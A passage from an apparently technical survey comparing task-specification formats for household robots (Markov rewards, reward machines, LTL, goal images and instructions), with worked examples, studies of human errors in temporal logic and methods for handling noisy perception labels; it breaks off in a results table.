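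The probability of satisfying the formula "never at the bottom" is 1 if $\alpha$ is 0, and 0 if $\alpha$ is even one in a million, as with the robot that might slip into the puddle. The formula therefore ranks $\pi_0$ above all the other policies and ranks the others equally, including the one that rolls over the edge immediately.

A reward machine can't produce this ranking. Let $c$ be the largest reward or penalty that the machine can pay at one step, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Until the fall, $\pi_\alpha$ and $\pi_0$ produce the same rewards. The chance of a fall by step $t$, counting from 0, is $1-(1-\alpha)^{t+1}$, and after a fall the rewards can differ by at most $2c$ per step. The difference in value between the two policies is therefore at most

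$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, 2c\left(1-(1-\alpha)^{t+1}\right) = \frac{2c\,\alpha}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma(1-\alpha))}$$

This shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ does. Suppose the machine gives every policy with $\alpha > 0$ the same value $v$. The value of $\pi_0$ must be arbitrarily close to $v$, so it equals $v$, and $\pi_0$ can't rank above the rest.

For example, a reward machine might give a single penalty of 1 for the fall. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a risk of one in a thousand per step lowers the expected return by about 0.01, and a risk of one in a million lowers it by about 0.00001. Many owners would prefer this to the LTL formula, under which a very careful robot scores no better than one that drives straight down the stairs. The jump in LTL also makes learning guarantees impossible for such formulas.

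The limit comes from discounting rather than the automaton. A reward of 1 for each step at the top, averaged over the long run, also gives 1 to $\pi_0$ and 0 to every other policy. But what happens only at the beginning doesn't affect a long-run average. If two routes end in the same place and the robot stays there forever, their averages are equal, even if one route went through the puddle.

### Counting

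Suppose a robot must water a plant on days 1, 3, 5 and so on, and may water it on other days too. An automaton with two states can check this by switching state every day and recording a failure if the robot doesn't water the plant while the automaton is in the "must water" state.

LTL can't express this requirement. *Temporalized logics and automata for time granularity* credits the result to Pierre Wolper in 1983. An obvious attempt is "water today, and whenever you water, water again two days later":

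$$\text{water} \wedge \mathsf{G}(\text{water} \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{X}\,\text{water})$$

This formula is too strict. If the robot waters the plant an extra time on day 2, the formula also requires it to water on days 4, 6, 8 and so on.

Other attempts in LTL fail too. Suppose a robot waters the plant every day except one. It meets the requirement if it skips day 100, but not if it skips day 101. But an LTL formula with $k$ "next" operators has the same truth value for every skipped day after day $k+1$. Adding "next" operators can make the formula correct for more days, but never for all of them.

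LTL describes exactly the *star-free* languages, a result that *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) credits to Kamp and to McNaughton and Papert. These are the sets of traces that a regular expression can describe using "not" but without the operator for repeating a pattern any number of times. Automata can recognise some properties that LTL cannot express, but *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (2026) shows that LTL can express any automaton-recognisable property of infinite traces that an agent can always pursue without memory.

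A simple remedy is to have the labelling function supply the proposition *odd day* from a calendar. The requirement then becomes G(odd day → water), and the formula doesn't have to count days.

Automata can't count without limit either. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a reward machine can't make rewards depend on how many times the agent has reached a state. If the robot must ring a bell once for every visitor who came that day, the machine needs a separate state for each possible number of visitors. For at most 20 visitors, 21 states can store the count, but no finite machine can handle any number of visitors.

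### Tasks beyond Markov reward

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of traces. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable.

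Another of their examples, adapted to a kitchen, shows why. A robot alternates between wiping dishes and wiping the floor, starting with either job with equal probability. It has a red cloth and a blue cloth. The owner doesn't mind which cloth it uses for which job, as long as it doesn't use the same one for both.

Let $V(i,j)$ be the value of using cloth $i$ for dishes and cloth $j$ for the floor. A Markov reward scores each job separately, so the value is a part that depends on $i$ plus a part that depends on $j$. It follows that

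$$V(\text{red},\text{blue}) + V(\text{blue},\text{red}) = V(\text{red},\text{red}) + V(\text{blue},\text{blue})$$

The two acceptable policies are on the left and the two unacceptable ones are on the right. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger, which is impossible. For instance, a reward of 1 for using the red cloth on dishes and 1 for using the blue one on the floor makes one acceptable policy the best of the four and the other the worst. A reward machine can store which cloth was used last and penalize using it again. Subramani and colleagues confirm that both reward machines and LTL can express this kind of task.

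Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting Markov rewards could express only some of the sets. The share they could express fell as the policies within a set became less alike. Given a complete description of a small environment, an efficient program can find a suitable reward or show that none exists. However, a task may have a suitable reward in each of two kitchens but no single reward that works in both.

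Skalse and Abate identify three further groups of tasks that Markov rewards mostly can't express.

**Several objectives.** A Markov reward can combine objectives only as a weighted sum. It can't express a strict priority, such as "stay dry, and use speed only to break ties". A very large penalty only approximates this. If touching the puddle carries a penalty of 100 and a faster route adds a reward of 1, the robot will still take the faster route when the risk of touching the puddle is below 1%.

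**Aversion to risk.** An owner may prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Taking the square root of each reward would capture this preference, since the certain option then scores 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66. But Skalse and Abate prove that, for any discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can apply such a transformation to the total reward of every possible trace. A designer who knows the environment can sometimes rewrite the rewards to get the same effect there, but the new rewards may fail in other environments. Planners such as LeWorldModel face a more basic obstacle, because the model predicts only one future for each plan and so can't represent a gamble's different possible outcomes.

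Some instructions concern what the agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". The robot must keep the option of returning but need not use it. Whether a state is acceptable depends on how the environment works, so no single Markov reward expresses the instruction in every environment. LTL can't express it either, because an LTL formula describes only what happens on a single trace. Computation tree logic can express it because its formulas describe branching futures.

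Skalse and Abate object that writing the reward for a particular environment would require detailed knowledge of it, which a reinforcement learning agent normally lacks. An agent with a world model is better placed because it can search for a way back. Nakamura and colleagues' latent safety filter already does something similar, since its value network estimates whether the robot can still avoid failure.

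Some tasks cannot be expressed with Markov rewards, reward machines or LTL. For example, an owner might want the cup to reach the shelf with at least 95% probability and not care about any improvement beyond that. All three formats average a score over possible traces, so if success scores higher than failure, a 99% chance of success must rank above a 95% chance. Shao mentions probabilistic temporal logics, which can state such thresholds directly.

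Whether anyone needs these extra tasks is debatable. Subramani and colleagues note that, when only finitely many traces are possible, any preference that no such average can express violates one of the standard axioms of rational choice. Strict priorities also violate these axioms, yet many people would want a robot to put safety first.

### Goal images

A single goal image describes the set of end states whose embeddings are close enough to its own. Since the usual planning cost depends only on the last predicted state, two plans that end in the same state have the same cost. A goal image therefore can't express an ordering of steps, a prohibition or a repetition, even with a better encoder.

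A goal image lets the planner rank plans by how close they end to the goal. If three plans end at squared distances of 0, 1 and 4, the planner can rank all three, which it can't do with an LTL formula when the outcomes are certain. But the encoder determines the ranking, so an owner who would rather find the cup in the sink than on the floor can't express that preference with a picture of the cup on the shelf.

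A sequence of images adds order but is still weaker than the kitchen formula. Suppose the first image shows the cup under the tap and the second shows it on the shelf. A robot that shelves the dirty cup, takes it down, rinses it and puts it back matches both images in order but breaks the rule against shelving an unrinsed cup. The sequence also doesn't rule out the puddle in the time between the two images.

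Sequences are also awkward when the order doesn't matter. Five errands can be done in 120 different orders, and each order needs its own sequence. A reward machine needs 32 states to record which errands are done, and an LTL formula needs only five short clauses joined by "and". Sequences have no branches, so they can't express "if the tap is broken, use the bucket".

Images can express more tasks when a formula connects them. In the Embedding Temporal Logic of Kapoor and colleagues, the formula specifies the order of the goals and what the agent must avoid.

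### Sentences

Natural language can express all of these tasks, including "water the plant every second day" and "make sure you can always get back to the charger". But a planner can act only on the distinctions that its score reflects.

In the Grounded World Model of Li and colleagues, a plan's cost is the negative cosine similarity between the vectors for the instruction and the predicted future. If the vectors for two instructions are a distance $d$ apart, switching from one instruction to the other changes a plan's cost by at most $d$. Suppose the vectors for "cross the wet floor" and "don't cross the wet floor" are 0.05 apart. Adding "don't" then changes each plan's cost by at most 0.05, so the robot will probably choose much the same route.

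Tests suggest that image-text models handle negation and word order poorly. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 79,000 examples from image, video and medical datasets. The models often did no better than chance. Fine-tuning on millions of captions that contained negation raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by up to 28%, so part of the weakness comes from the training data. *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) found that models were also insensitive to word order. Such a model would barely distinguish "rinse the cup, then shelve it" from "shelve the cup, then rinse it".

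Newer embedding models may do better. The Grounded World Model followed the one negated instruction it was given in all five trials from the main camera, but the negation was about which object to pick up, not what to avoid along the way. The planner also did better with split instructions, which may mean that the embedding captured the structure of a whole sentence less well.

Some systems rely less on the encoder. Semantic World Models can turn a prohibition into a plain question with the desired answer "no", so the model doesn't have to interpret a negated instruction. STeP translates the instruction into a signal temporal logic formula, which preserves negation and order if the translation is correct. But STeP can only specify tasks that this logic can express, so "make sure you can get back" would have to become something simpler, like "stay within two metres of the charger".

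### Task types and formats

The table compares the formats on tasks from this section. A sentence can express every task in the table, so the last column lists the words whose meaning the planner's score must capture.

| Task | One goal image | Sequence of images | LTL formula | Reward machine | Key words in a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish with the cup on the shelf | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | "on the shelf" |
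| Rinse the cup, then shelve it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | "then" |
| Never cross the wet floor | No | No | Yes | Yes | "never" |
| Do five errands in any order | Only if the final scene shows all five results | One order per sequence | Yes | Yes | "in any order" |
| Keep returning to the kitchen forever | No | Only if a program restarts the sequence | Yes | Only roughly, with discounting | "keep" |
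| Water the plant every second day | No | No | Only with a calendar proposition | Yes | "every second" |
| Ring once per visitor, with no upper limit | No | No | No | No | "once per" |
| Rank three certain outcomes as the owner chooses | No, the encoder sets the ranking | No, the encoder sets the ranking | No | Yes | "rather than" |
| Always be able to return to the charger | No | No | No | No | "able to" |
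| Succeed at least 95% of the time, with no credit for more | No | No | No | No | "at least" |

Adding a safety formula to a goal image changes the third row to "yes".

More expressive formats are generally harder to optimise. The most expressive formalism in the study by Subramani and colleagues is a ranking of all policies. It can express any task by definition, but an environment with just 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰, or about a million, policies that choose a fixed action in each state. Another highly expressive formalism combines many rewards and may need one for every possible transition, or 400 in the same environment. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms is practical to optimise in general, and they leave open how best to balance expressiveness against ease of optimisation.

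The trade-off is different for a planner with a world model. The cross-entropy method can score plans with any rule that a program can compute from a predicted trace, including one that requires unlimited counting, as long as the plan covers the whole task. The kitchen formula expresses the chore exactly but gives every failing plan the same score. Nearly all plans get different scores if the planner uses the distance to a goal image instead, but that distance doesn't take the puddle into account.

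## What each format leaves open, and how people misstate tasks

An owner can give the robot the wrong task even in a format that can express the whole chore. The statement may allow behaviour the owner doesn't want, or it may have one precise meaning that differs from what the owner intended.

### Irrelevant details in a goal image

A goal image doesn't show which of its details matter to the task, though *Act2Goal* (Zhou et al.) describes visual goals as unambiguous. A photograph of the cup on the shelf also records the arm's pose and the light, and it may include a book that someone left on the counter. If someone has since put the book away, the planner can improve its objective value by putting the book back on the counter.

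When Nair and colleagues introduced LOReL in 2021, they argued for language on the grounds that goal images can specify more than the person wants. LOReL learned from recorded robot data and written descriptions of that data.

The extra details can change which plan the planner picks. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for the cup's position and one for the arm's pose (real embeddings mix such things together). The goal photograph gives (5, 4). Plan A shelves the cup but leaves the arm stretched out, and ends at (5, 7). Plan B moves the arm into the photographed pose but leaves the cup on the counter, and ends at (3, 4). The squared distance to the goal is 9 for A and 4 for B, so the planner picks B. Researchers have measured this kind of neglect in real planners (see "Whether planners pursue the goal image they are given").

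One remedy is to supply several photographs and let a program work out what they have in common. The planner can then divide each squared difference by how much that number varies between the photographs:

$$J = \sum_i \frac{(\hat z_{H,i} - \mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of the $i$-th number. Suppose three photographs give (5.0, 4), (5.1, 1) and (4.9, 7). The means are 5 and 4, and the variances are 0.01 and 9. Plan A now costs 1 and plan B costs 400, so the planner shelves the cup.

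This works only if the photographs differ in everything that doesn't matter. If the cup's handle points left in all three, the planner will treat that direction as part of the task.

A mask is more direct. The owner marks the cup and its place on the shelf, and the planner compares only the marked parts of the image. This would suit DINO-WM's patch vectors better than LeWorldModel's single vector. The mask still doesn't specify whether the owner wants this particular cup, any cup, or a cup with its handle to the left. Goal-VLA drops such details by keeping only the object's position and orientation, but that also removes any difference between a clean cup and a dirty one.

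### Gaps in an instruction

A one-sentence instruction leaves most of the task unspecified. The owner may say "the cup" when there are four, not say which shelf to put it on, or leave out a constraint that seemed too obvious to mention, such as staying out of the puddle.

An unclear reference is the easiest of these for a robot to detect, because it can count the objects that fit. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026), a vision-language model lists the visible attributes of each candidate, and the robot looks for the attribute that would narrow the choice most. Suppose two of four cups are blue, one is red and one is white, while two are tall and two are short. Picking out one cup takes 2 bits of information. Asking about colour provides 1.5 bits on average and asking about height provides 1, so colour is the better question.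 The method also favours questions that people find easy to answer, since a wrong answer leads to more questions. *Take That for Me* (2025) deals with words like "that", which may refer to something outside the robot's view. The system first tries to identify the object, and asks only if it fails.

Some references depend on facts that a camera cannot capture. One of the ten ambiguous instructions in *OntoPlan* (2026) is to move "the vase Anna gifted me" to "my bedroom", in a house with four bedrooms. The robot asked whether a vase in the living room was the right one and which bedroom the user meant. It completed the task when the user answered, but not when it received a fixed automatic reply.

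To find missing details, *CIRRA* (2026) checks that each action in an instruction matches exactly one of the robot's skills, and that the instruction or the scene determines where the action should happen. If either check fails, the robot asks a question and offers a short list of interpretations. In a kitchen with one shelf, "put the cup on the shelf" would pass both checks, even though it leaves out the rinsing and the puddle.

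A robot that asked about every gap in its instructions would annoy its user, so *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) sorts ambiguous instructions by what the robot should do about them. The dataset has 1,000 kitchen tasks, each in a clear and an ambiguous version. In one task, the clear version asks the robot to pour coffee into "a ceramic mug", while the ambiguous version asks only for "a mug" when there is also a glass one.

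- **Preferences (42% of tasks).** Only the user knows the answer, so the robot should always ask.
- **Common sense (42.5%).** The robot should usually work out the answer itself. Nobody wants to be asked whether to wash the vegetables for a salad.
- **Safety (15.5%).** The robot should again rarely need to ask, for example about which plate can go in the microwave. But a wrong guess is more serious here, so an obvious question is easier to forgive.

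The puddle belongs in the safety group, since most owners would expect a robot to stay out of it without being told.

### Deciding when to ask

An early method for this decision is KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model lists several possible next actions and gives each a probability. Conformal calibration, which SLS² also uses for its safety margins, sets a cutoff so that the actions above it include the right one with a chosen probability. If only one action is above the cutoff, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks. With a cutoff of 0.2, a robot that gives the ceramic mug a probability of 0.5 and the glass mug 0.45 would ask which one to use.

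When Ivanova and colleagues reran KnowNo on its own 300 tasks, it succeeded in 79% of them and asked for help in 80%. Only 170 of the tasks are ambiguous, so it must have asked about many clear ones too. On the new kitchen tasks, KnowNo and two related methods tended to ask either always or never. With GPT-4, each method kept more options open for the ambiguous version of a task than for the clear version in at most 20% of pairs. The models often gave their first choice such a high probability that no other option passed the cutoff. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results may not hold for current ones.

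KnowNo only chooses between acting and asking. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, adds refusal and bases the choice on the cost of each mistake. The system estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, then picks the response with the lowest expected loss. The operator sets the losses, which in the main tests were:

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
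|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an instruction is 90% likely to be clear and 10% likely to be ambiguous. The expected loss is 0.5 for executing it and 0.9 for asking, so the robot executes it. If the instruction is instead 90% likely to be clear and 10% likely to be unsafe, the expected loss is 2 for executing it and 1.1 for asking, so the robot asks.

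CATWAY's average loss on household instructions was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler systems, one of which had the costs in its prompt. CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. Without refitting, it was significantly better in 9 of 18 comparisons in two new robot settings and never significantly worse. The tests used three small language models and covered only decisions about text. Each decision required eleven model outputs instead of one.

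CATWAY can flag an instruction that breaks one of the safety rules in its description of the scene. But "Put the cup on the shelf" breaks no rule, because the danger comes from a route the planner hasn't chosen yet. A planner with a world model could in principle compare its best plans and ask the owner when those plans differ in a way that might matter, such as whether the robot's wheels get wet.

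### A clear formula for the wrong task

A temporal logic formula's verdict on a trace is definite, but it can still be the wrong one. Suppose the owner wants the robot to rinse the cup and then shelve it. Two formulas look right:

$$\text{(1)}\quad \mathsf{F}(\text{rinsed} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{shelf}) \qquad\qquad \text{(2)}\quad (\neg\text{shelf}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{rinsed}) \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{shelf}$$

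Formula 2 is the kitchen formula without the puddle. The trace ∅, {shelf}, {rinsed}, {shelf} violates it because the robot shelves the cup before rinsing it. The same trace satisfies formula 1 because the robot finishes rinsing at the third step and the cup is on the shelf at the fourth.

Every trace that satisfies formula 2 also satisfies formula 1. An owner therefore needs an example of bad behaviour to find the mistake in formula 1, because examples of good behaviour satisfy it too. Formula 2 is also incomplete, because it allows the robot to drop the rinsed cup on the floor on the way to the shelf, or to take the cup down again a moment after shelving it.

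A reward machine can contain the same mistake. The machine for the kitchen chore has a row that moves it from Start to Failed if the cup reaches the shelf unrinsed. If its author forgot that row and the machine stayed in Start, the robot could shelve the dirty cup, rinse it, shelve it again and still collect the full reward. Filling in a table prompts the author to consider each combination of machine state and event, though machines written by foundation models have had missing transitions.

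### How often people get temporal logic wrong

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They asked people with some training in LTL to translate short statements between English and LTL, in both directions. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

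| Group | English to LTL | LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 47% | 24% |

Writing formulas was about twice as error-prone as reading them. The most common mistake was leaving out "always". For the kitchen robot, that would mean writing ¬wet, which keeps the robot out of the puddle only at the first step, instead of G ¬wet. Some students also assumed that a proposition stays the same unless the formula mentions a change. On that assumption, formula 1 would seem to rule out an early trip to the shelf.

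Some of the errors came from ambiguous English. Greenman and colleagues classed 18 of the first group's wrong answers as correct under another reasonable reading of the question. For example, "Blue will turn on" may or may not mean that the blue light has to be off first.

Siu, Leahy and Mann studied whether people can check a formula that someone else has written. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), 62 people saw a starting position in a capture-the-flag game and an STL specification for the robots' movements. They had to say whether satisfying the specification would guarantee a win, could lead to a loss, or was impossible.

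Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored 50% on average. Participants tended to choose that answer, and they were wrong more often than right about specifications that allowed a loss. Knowledge of formal methods helped somewhat, but participants who had it tended to be overconfident.

A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested 55 people on a simpler question with two possible answers. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two of the three groups had to draw example paths before they answered. This roughly doubled the time they took, but they scored 66% and 67%, not significantly better than the 62% of the group that simply answered. One participant described a more promising approach, imagining that the robot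 was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. This kind of search for bad behaviour would expose the flaw in formula 1.

An owner might do better with a formula as short as the kitchen one, since the follow-up's specifications were far longer, at 43 to 97 symbols. But neither study found that complexity significantly affected accuracy within the range it tested.

### Formulas written by language models

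An owner who can't write temporal logic can have a language model do it. STeP does this with GPT-5.4 and safely completes 80% of tasks overall, which suggests that most of the formulas were good enough. Torshizi and colleagues report 100% for requirements about order and preconditions, though with only eight tasks, and about 74% for requirements about space or time. These figures also reflect planning and control errors, and the researchers don't report how often the formula matched the instruction.

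STeP succeeded in 69% and 89% of trials on two sets of altered tasks, where the changes concerned which object to move or where to put it. It succeeded in only 16% on a third set, where the change could affect the kind of goal, such as turning something on instead of opening it. Torshizi and colleagues think new wording can easily lead the model to choose the wrong predicate.

Small mistakes can easily slip through when a model translates a request into a formal language. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues describe asking GPT-5 in September 2025 for a regular expression that accepts dates in day-month-year order. The pattern they print accepts month-day-year instead, so it would reject 25-12-2026. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but even a perfect translation would leave open whether an owner minds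 a dirty cup briefly touching the shelf.

### Reading formulas back and showing examples

One safeguard is to translate the formula back into English and ask the owner to confirm it. For formula 1, the translation might be "at some point the cup has been rinsed, and at some point after that it is on the shelf". That is close to what the owner asked for, so the owner would probably approve it. The available evidence is also discouraging. Siu and colleagues tested indented English text and decision trees, and neither improved accuracy significantly over raw formulas. Their English was a literal translation, however, and a language model could write a clearer explanation that points out unusual cases.

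Prasad and colleagues show people examples instead. Their tool, PICK, works in four steps:

1. A language model or another source supplies several candidate formulas for the user's description.
2. A program finds traces that some candidates accept and others reject.
3. The user accepts or rejects each trace, or marks it as unsure.
4. The tool drops a candidate after two answers that conflict with it, and continues until at most one candidate is left.

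For the kitchen chore, PICK could show the owner the trace that satisfies formula 1 but violates formula 2. An owner who can't read either formula can still say whether the dirty cup may go on the shelf first. If the owner's answers eliminate every candidate, PICK reports this, so the owner knows that the description or the candidates need more work.

Using PICK, 50 people recruited online without regard to LTL knowledge chose the right formula for three LTL problems 56% of the time. People trained in LTL had written the right formula for the same problems 43% of the time in *Little Tricky Logic* and 44% in a later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. The comparison favours PICK because its users chose from a list that always included the right formula, while the others had to write their own. Nearly all the advantage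 came from one problem, in which a red light had to be on exactly once. One of the wrong formulas accepts a light that comes on twice, since it uses "eventually" where the correct formula uses "until", just as formula 1 does.

Prasad and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, using regular expressions and access rules, in which a control group chose from the same candidates without seeing examples. On two of the four regular-expression problems, seeing examples raised accuracy from 22% to at least 60% and from 26% to at least 66%. The second of these problems had no correct candidate, so users had to reject them all. For the access rules, accuracy rose from 40–46% to 60–70%, although some individual differences could be due to chance.

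Experts can benefit from examples too. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) turns dangerous driving situations into STL formulas. The researchers have backgrounds in logic but still used a tool that generates example traces to find where their draft formulas differed from what they meant.

### Who can notice a mistake

The robot's own checks are of little use when the task statement is wrong. A monitor running formula 1 would report success after the robot put a dirty cup on the shelf, and the value of a goal-image planner's cost function would fall as the robot carried the book back to the counter. A person has to notice the mistake, and who can do so depends on the format.

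| Format | Likely mistake | Who can notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal image | It includes details that don't matter | The owner can see the details, but not how much weight the encoder gives them |
| Instruction | It omits a detail or an obvious constraint | The owner, if the robot asks the right question or shows its plan |
| Temporal logic formula | It has a precise but unintended meaning | A trained reader some of the time, or the owner if a tool shows a revealing trace |
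| Reward machine | It lacks a transition or has badly chosen rewards | Someone who checks every row, or the owner with the help of example traces |
| Goal with a safety formula | The list of prohibitions is incomplete | Someone who knows the kitchen and thinks of the missing danger |

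## Whether formal propositions survive learned perception

On a real robot, the labelling function behind a formula or reward machine is a neural network that processes camera images. Critics argue that the formula is therefore only as exact as the network that labels *rinsed* true or false. Supporters reply that when a network labels a few propositions separately, people can count its errors on each one, and a program can correct for some of them. A single score for a whole instruction makes it harder to find which part went wrong.

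### How small errors add up

Suppose the detector for *rinsed* has a false-positive rate of 1%, so it wrongly reports *rinsed* in one of every 100 frames in which the robot hasn't just finished rinsing. The kitchen machine leaves Start at the first such report and never goes back. If the errors are independent, the probability that it advances wrongly within 100 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

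A detector that is right 99% of the time can therefore let the robot shelve a dirty cup in most attempts. A missed detection makes the robot rinse the cup again, because *Rinsed* is true at only one step and the machine stays in Start if the detector misses that frame.

A report of a rare event is also weaker evidence than the sensor's accuracy suggests. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) give the example of an office with 108 grid cells, two of which have a coffee machine. The sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. If the agent is equally likely to be in any cell, an average of 100 readings per cell would give about 198 correct reports of coffee and 106 false ones, so a report of coffee is correct only 65% of the time.

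Real errors are rarely independent, so the basic calculation overstates the risk for a given average error rate. A cup with a shiny glaze that looks wet in one frame will probably look wet in the next. If errors come in runs of ten frames, the machine has about ten chances to go wrong instead of 100, and the risk falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If the detector is either wrong for the whole chore or right throughout, the risk is 1%.

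But correlation also defeats the easiest remedy, which is to let the machine advance only after two reports in a row. This reduces the risk from independent errors from 63% to about 1%, but the risk from ten-frame errors stays at 10% because the second report repeats the first mistake.

### Early experiments with noisy labels

Most research on reward machines avoided the problem by reading labels from the simulator. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, gave agents imperfect labels instead and compared three ways of tracking the machine's state:

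- **Naive tracking** treats the most likely label as true.
- **Independent belief updating** keeps a probability for each machine state and treats every label as new evidence.
- **Temporal dependency modelling** trains a network to estimate the machine's state directly from everything the agent has observed.

In the simplest example, a robot has to dig up gold, and it gives one cell a 30% chance of containing some. If it treats each dig in that cell as independent, its belief that it has gold is 30% after one dig, 51% after two, and $1 - 0.7^k$ after $k$, which is 97% after ten. The correct probability stays at 30%, since the cell either contains gold or doesn't. The trained robot dug in the same places repeatedly.

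A similar error stopped an agent from cleaning a simulated kitchen. Each of three chores had a one-in-three chance of being done already, but the agent couldn't check without going in. Independent updating counted that chance again at every step, so after ten steps in the foyer the agent's belief that any given chore was done had reached 98%. It wandered around outside and left the chores undone. With naive tracking, the agent assumed that the chores were not done, went in and did them.

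In a driving task, naive tracking led to dangerous behaviour. The agent's camera faced forwards, so it couldn't see the traffic light when it reversed through the junction. Because the light was red less than half the time, the tracker always recorded that the agent had not run a red light, and the agent learned to reverse through. With independent updating, the agent waited for green. These agents received correct rewards during training, so a faulty record of their progress was enough to cause the dangerous behaviour.

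Temporal dependency modelling did about as well as perfect labels in every test. But it needs recordings labelled with the states of one particular reward machine, so each new task requires new labels and more training. This loses much of the appeal of propositions, which is that an owner can recombine them into new tasks.

Li, Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to label images from the driving task. It labelled them nearly as well as a network trained on correct labels, though it only had to name the colour of a cell.

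### A probability for each machine state

Parac and Ardon also track a belief over machine states, but they add information about what can happen in each state. Let $\tilde L$ be the set of propositions that the network reports and $L$ the set that is actually true. The probability of moving from machine state $u$ to $u'$ and getting the report $\tilde L$ is

$$C[u, u', \tilde L] = \sum_{L} P(L \mid u)\; \mathbf{1}[\delta_u(u, L) = u']\; P(\tilde L \mid L)$$

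- $P(L \mid u)$ is how likely $L$ is in machine state $u$, before the network processes the image.
- The middle term is 1 if $L$ moves the machine from $u$ to $u'$, and 0 otherwise.
- $P(\tilde L \mid L)$ is how likely the report is if $L$ is true. It comes from the network's measured rates of true and false positives for each proposition.

The new belief $b_t$ combines this with the old one and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1:

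$$b_t(u') = \frac{\sum_u b_{t-1}(u)\, C[u, u', \tilde L]}{\sum_{u''} \sum_u b_{t-1}(u)\, C[u, u'', \tilde L]}$$

Suppose a machine has only two states, Start and Rinsed, and is certainly in Start before the current step. The robot has a 2% chance of finishing a rinse at any step, and the detector reports 90% of real rinses and has a false-positive rate of 1%. The probability of a real rinse that the detector reports is 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, and the probability of a false alarm is 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098. If the detector reports *rinsed*, the belief in Rinsed is therefore 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.0098), or about 65%.

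| Report | Belief in Start | Belief in Rinsed |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 100% | 0% |
| *rinsed* | 35% | 65% |
| nothing | 35% | 65% |
| *rinsed* | 12% | 88% |

The policy receives this belief along with the camera image, so it can learn that a cup with a 65% chance of being clean is worth rinsing again. However, the formula assumes that errors are independent. If the same shiny glaze caused both reports, the second report should have left the belief at 65%.

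Parac and colleagues use a belief of this kind while learning the reward machine itself from noisy recordings. Their program learns a new machine when the belief at the end of an attempt too often fails to match whether the attempt succeeded. Agents with the learned machines performed about as well as agents with handwritten ones.

### Ruling out impossible transitions

Many false reports describe something that can't have happened yet. Parac and Ardon give a language model a description of the environment's physical constraints, such as the need to unlock a drawer before opening it. The language model then adds unlocking as a separate state in the reward machine, even if the task doesn't mention it. While the drawer is locked, a false report of "drawer open" can't complete the task.

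In the kitchen, water must be running before the robot can rinse the cup, so the machine could have an extra state between Start and Rinsed. Suppose both detectors have independent 1% false-positive rates, and the machine returns to Start whenever the tap detector reports that the tap is off. The machine wrongly reaches Rinsed only if a false report of running water comes just before a false report of *rinsed*. Over 100 steps with the tap off, this lowers the risk from 63% to about 1%. The extra state doesn't help once the water is actually running.

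The term $P(L \mid u)$ can also rule out impossible combinations. In one of Parac and Ardon's examples, an agent must reach a red object in a world where every object has both a colour and a shape. The network detects red but no shape. Naive tracking would count the task as complete, but 94% of the belief stays on "not there yet". If the network detects both red and a circle, 84% of the belief moves to "complete".

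### RM-VLM in three simulated worlds

Parac and Ardon tested their system, RM-VLM, in a grid world with coloured shapes, a robot-arm simulation with a lockable drawer and window, and a three-dimensional room seen in first person. Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 31 billion parameters, labelled recorded images. A small network then learned to reproduce those labels fast enough to use at run time, and the agents learned their policies from the same recordings.

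The table gives success rates in percent. "Best rival" is the best of three methods without a reward machine: copying the recordings, rewarding progress as estimated by a vision-language model (VLM), and giving a reward when a VLM judges the whole task complete. The methods in the last three columns all use reward machines.

| Task | Best rival | Naive tracking | Full belief | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
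| **Grid world** | | | | |
| Three triangles in order | 31 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, repeatedly* | 34 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
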